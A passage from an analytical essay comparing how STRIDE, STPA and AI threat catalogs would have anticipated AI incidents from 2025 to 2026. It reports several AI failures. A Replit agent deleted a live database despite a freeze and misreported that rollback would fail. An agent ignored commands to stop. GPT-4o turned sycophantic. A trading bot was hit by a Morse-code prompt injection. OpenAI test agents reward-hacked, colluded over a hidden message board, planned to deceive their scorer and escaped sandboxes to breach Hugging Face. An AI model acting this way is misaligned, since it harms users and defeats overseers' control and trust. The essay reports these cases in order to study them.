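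Definitions of an incident also differ, so the same threat model could get a different recall score under each one. Suppose the mail assistant starts deleting an inbox and its user stops it in time. The AI Incident Database would accept this as a near harm. Under the OECD's definition it would be at most a hazard. The EU's AI Act requires reports only of serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or major disruption of critical infrastructure. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, covers some events that have hurt nobody, such as a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

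Even the labels on recorded incidents are uncertain. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently classified ten incidents. Their agreement on the severity of harm was only fair by convention, with a weighted kappa of 0.31 (the weighting penalizes large disagreements more). Language models did best on the labels for cause, which include intent, so the split between intentional and unintentional incidents is probably among the more reliable figures, though ten incidents are too few to be sure.

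### Anticipated and recorded harms

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) is the broadest comparison of expected and actual harms. It draws on nearly half a million model cards, the documents developers publish to describe their models. Only 64,116 of the cards had a section on risks. Those sections contained 37,401 mentions of risk, which the paper condenses into 2,863 risks. It compares these developers' concerns with those of researchers, as collected in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and with the harms in the AI Incident Database.

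Developers wrote mainly about technical problems such as bias, while researchers emphasized effects on society. Both groups gave little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are among the most common harms in the database. Reporting bias explains part of this apparently large omission. Scam victims complain and police issue warnings, whereas someone who gets a slightly biased answer may never notice. A model card also describes one model, and its developer may see fraud as a crime by the user rather than a risk of the model.

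*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethical incidents and recorded who caused and who disclosed each one. Many resulted from poor organizational decisions or violations of the law. A data flow diagram does not include managers or laws, so a team could examine every element and still miss these causes.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) covers only attacks. It compiles 93 threats, of which 26 came from incidents in ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers. It reports several that ATLAS did not cover, such as stealing a commercial language model through its public interface. Because most of the threats came from papers, the comparison mainly shows gaps in ATLAS relative to research, rather than to attacks criminals have carried out.

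None of these studies follows a system from a dated threat model until something goes wrong. The closest substitute is to look up what each method already offered an analyst at the time of a given incident.

### Eight incidents and three methods

The eight incidents below date from 2025 and 2026. I chose them to span different kinds of failure, so they are not a representative sample. For STRIDE, the relevant documents are the 1999 paper and Microsoft's 2006 guide. For STPA, it is the 2018 handbook. The AI-specific catalogs changed quickly, so only editions from before each incident count:

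- OWASP's list for language models (November 2024);
- OWASP's guide to threats against agents (February 2025);
- Microsoft's list of agent failures (April 2025);
- OWASP's list for agents (December 2025).

A method gets one of three verdicts. *Specific prompt* means it would have directed an analyst to the right component and the right kind of cause. *Name only* means one of its categories fits the failure, but the analyst would have had to supply the cause. *No prompt* means neither is true. The verdicts are my own judgments, made with hindsight, not measurements of recall.

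### Flattery from GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said in a May 2 post that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, had weakened the reward that kept sycophancy in check.

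No STRIDE category would have led an analyst to this failure, because every answer reached its user unaltered. The catalogs were little better. OWASP's list for language models includes misinformation, but a model can praise a terrible plan without saying anything false.

Whether STPA would find this failure depends on whether the analysis includes training. If it does, an analyst would have to consider when the reward could be unsafe, and one obvious case is a thumbs-up for an answer that pleases the user but harms them.

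### Agents that delete data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. It then told Lemkin, incorrectly, that a rollback would not work.

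An analyst using STRIDE would have considered tampering with the database, which was the right component and the right kind of damage, but would probably have pictured an intruder as the cause. The catalogs came much closer to what happened. Under "excessive agency," OWASP describes software that needs only to read a database but has permission to change and delete its contents. Microsoft's list, published three months before the incident, includes an agent that deletes existing records to make room for new ones.

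An analyst using STPA would have identified the delete command and then reasons why the agent might give it at the wrong time, such as a false belief about the state of the database. The Replit agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. A model's explanation of its own behavior may be invented, but this one describes the kind of scenario an analyst identifies in the fourth step of STPA.

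Seven months later, in a similar incident, an agent running on OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. This closely matches the example of the mail assistant that empties an inbox. OWASP's 2024 entry on excessive agency includes a similar example, in which software deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

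The second failure is that the agent ignored the user's commands. STRIDE would prompt an analyst to consider someone blocking the flow from user to agent, but not an agent that receives a command and ignores it. STPA covers this directly, because its handbook tells analysts to consider commands that the recipient never carries out as well as commands that nobody gives.

### Bad advice and a flooded road

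In March 2026, an AI agent inside Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to unauthorized employees. STRIDE covers the result under information disclosure, and OWASP covers the cause under misinformation, but neither connects the two. An STPA control structure includes the people who act on a system's output, so an analyst would consider whether wrong information could lead an employee to give an unsafe command. In the study by Rismani and colleagues, a sepsis warning similarly leads a doctor to order the wrong test.

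In April 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway. Such a case falls under lack of capability or robustness, the largest group of system failures in the database. STRIDE and the security catalogs had no prompt for it. It is almost a textbook case for STPA, because the command "drive on" is safe on a dry road but unsafe in a flood. Engineers using STPA still have to think of floods, but floods are a familiar hazard for cars.

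### Attacks on deployed agents

In May 2026, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category fits this attack but, as with other prompt injections, doesn't suggest how an attacker would do it. OWASP's 2024 entry on prompt injection describes attackers who encode their instructions to get past filters. It doesn't mention Morse code, but a developer who read it would know not to rely on a filter that looks for suspicious English.

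An analyst using STPA would have identified the unsafe transfer, and the developers might then have required approval for large sums. STPA has no list of attack techniques, so the analyst would have had to think of the encoded message without help.

Later that month, Meta's AI support bot reportedly let people take over high-profile Instagram accounts. Tricking a support desk into handing over an account is an old fraud, and STRIDE handles it as its inventors intended. The pair "user, spoofing" leads an analyst to consider how the bot verifies a user's identity. The OWASP list for agents includes the misuse of an agent's identity and privileges, and in STPA, "grant access" is a command that is unsafe when it gives the wrong person access.

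### OpenAI's test agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can write a working attack on a software flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to cut them off from the internet and from one another, though they could install software from a shared internal repository. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Between July 11 and July 13, agents from these tests broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

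In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstruct how this happened. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in the shared repository. One of the agents looking for ways to cheat set up a message board there on July 8. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

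Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained it, a check OpenAI had apparently never set up. So they spent days on elaborate plans to deceive the scorer instead of simply submitting the answers, which would have passed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

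OpenAI's technical report describes the agents' motive somewhat differently, as wanting to find the solutions online. Either way, this was reward hacking on a much larger scale than in the laboratory experiments. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could redact the text, though the investigators say they noted any removal important to their conclusions. They could not run the main model, and they relied on other AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Commenters in a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, objected that the team was too small and that one of the models reading the transcripts had taken part in the attack.

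The incident contains at least three failures, and the methods differ on each.

First, agents got out of the test environment. STRIDE can find this failure if the analyst treats the agents as possible attackers, and OpenAI's use of sandboxes suggests that it did. Both the agents and the outside world could reach the repository, so checking the repository for elevation of privilege would direct the analyst to the right part of the system. An analyst using STPA would reach the same part by listing every command an agent could send to the repository. The catalogs' entries on rogue agents describe the behavior but not the route out.

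Second, hundreds of separate agents cooperated. OpenAI had not intended any connection between them, so a diagram of the design would have had no arrow between them to examine. OWASP's and Microsoft's entries on multi-agent systems mostly concern agents that developers have connected on purpose. They provide a name for what happened but little reason to look for it in a test of isolated agents.

The third is that nobody stopped the tests in time. STRIDE and the catalogs cover little of a developer's own decision-making. But in STPA, "stop the evaluation" is a command, and the first of the method's four questions about any command is what happens if nobody gives it.

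### The verdicts

| Failure | STRIDE | AI-specific catalogs | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | No prompt | No prompt | Specific if training is included, otherwise no prompt |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Name only | Specific | Specific |
| OpenClaw agent deletes emails and ignores commands to stop | Name only | Specific | Specific |
| Meta's internal agent gives harmful advice | Name only | Name only | Specific |
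| Robotaxi enters a flood | No prompt | No prompt | Specific |
| Trading bot obeys a Morse code message | Name only | Specific | Name only |
| Support bot enables account takeovers | Specific | Specific | Specific |
| OpenAI's agents leave the test environment | Specific | Name only | Specific |
| OpenAI's agents cooperate | No prompt | Name only | No prompt |
| OpenAI does not stop the tests in time | No prompt | No prompt | Specific |

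The STPA column makes the method look better than it should. STPA's questions apply to any command an analyst has drawn in the control diagram, and the right command is easy to draw after an incident. A team analyzing Meta's agent in advance might have left out the employees who followed its advice. Hindsight affects the catalogs less because their examples were already published, in the same words, before the incident.

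A stricter scorer could also change some verdicts. The Replit agent disobeyed an explicit freeze, and neither OWASP's example nor Microsoft's involves disobedience. A scorer who considers disobedience essential to the cause would change the verdict to "name only." The last three rows come from one incident, so counting rows would give that incident three times the weight of the others.

It is still fairly clear that STRIDE gives specific prompts when a person or an AI agent poses as someone else or breaks through a boundary. For damage done with legitimate permissions, it usually names the damage but leaves the analyst to find the cause. The catalogs do best on failures that someone had already described in detail, including some with no attacker.

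### Foreseen but not acted on

OpenAI had considered that agents might reach the internet. It says its controls addressed risks including "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity." It also had warnings that the controls were failing.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 to 13 | Agents with training tasks they could not complete probed the repository and left notes for one another | The notes grew into a message board |
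| May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were still using a board in late June |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 4 and 5 | The repository failed under the agents' activity, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took it offline and blocked the routes they had used |
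| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 8 | | Agents found a new way to leave messages and set up another board |

A better list of threats would not have helped much on June 27. The responders already knew that agents were using the repository as a message board and as a way into the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights the decision to let the test continue. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate the significance of the board. People in one part of the company had the information, but it did not reach those who could have acted on it.

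OpenAI responded in July by closing specific routes, but it did not remove the agents' reasons for looking for them. The tests still contained impossible tasks. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter relays an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI describes the incident as a "rare and unexpected confluence of events," including impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents, but all three had already occurred together in May.

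OpenAI also ran the tests without the automatic review system from its commercial products. It later ran that system on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

Carlucci and colleagues had described part of this failure, a late shutdown, in a hazard analysis published in June 2026. They attributed the delay to slow approval or a warning stuck in a queue, whereas OpenAI's staff read the warning promptly and decided not to stop. The analysis also concerned a coding agent rather than a security test. I count this as a partial match, and a fairly impressive one, given that Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents.

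Hindsight makes the June decision look worse than it may have been. Sidhu and colleagues note that monitoring systems can produce more alerts than people can easily check. A port scan must also have seemed less alarming during a hacking test than it would have elsewhere. People with more time also underestimated the notes. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an investigator recalls seeing reports that agents were "leaving notes" for each other and assuming that the reports might be garbled. A commenter on LessWrong wrote that such behavior had been predicted long ago in general terms, but admitted to not having predicted the details accurately.

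The GPT-4o update followed a similar course. Researchers had studied sycophancy for years, and OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid it in published guidelines. Before the release, some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update despite the testers' concern because its other tests and trials with users looked good. The company later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

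For data deletion, the delay occurs between companies as well as within them. OWASP published its warning about deletions made without confirmation in 2024. The Replit case followed in July 2025 and was widely publicized, and Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. In November 2026, according to the OECD monitor, Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a year's worth of law professor William Baude's lecture notes during a routine editing task. Baude recovered the files. By then, any developer who consulted a catalog could have found the threat, so another catalog entry would have added nothing.

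Failing to act on a known threat is a different problem from an omission or a blind spot, and recall cannot detect it. A threat model that listed the inbox deletion would score a hit whether the developers added a working confirmation step, added one that didn't work, or did nothing. EchoLeak is a different case, because Microsoft had acted but its defenses had gaps.

Incident reports rarely contain enough information to tell these cases apart. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organizations keep records of the risks they assumed, the safeguards they documented and the people they escalated problems to. With those records, an investigator could check whether a threat was missing from the list or was listed but had no one responsible for it.
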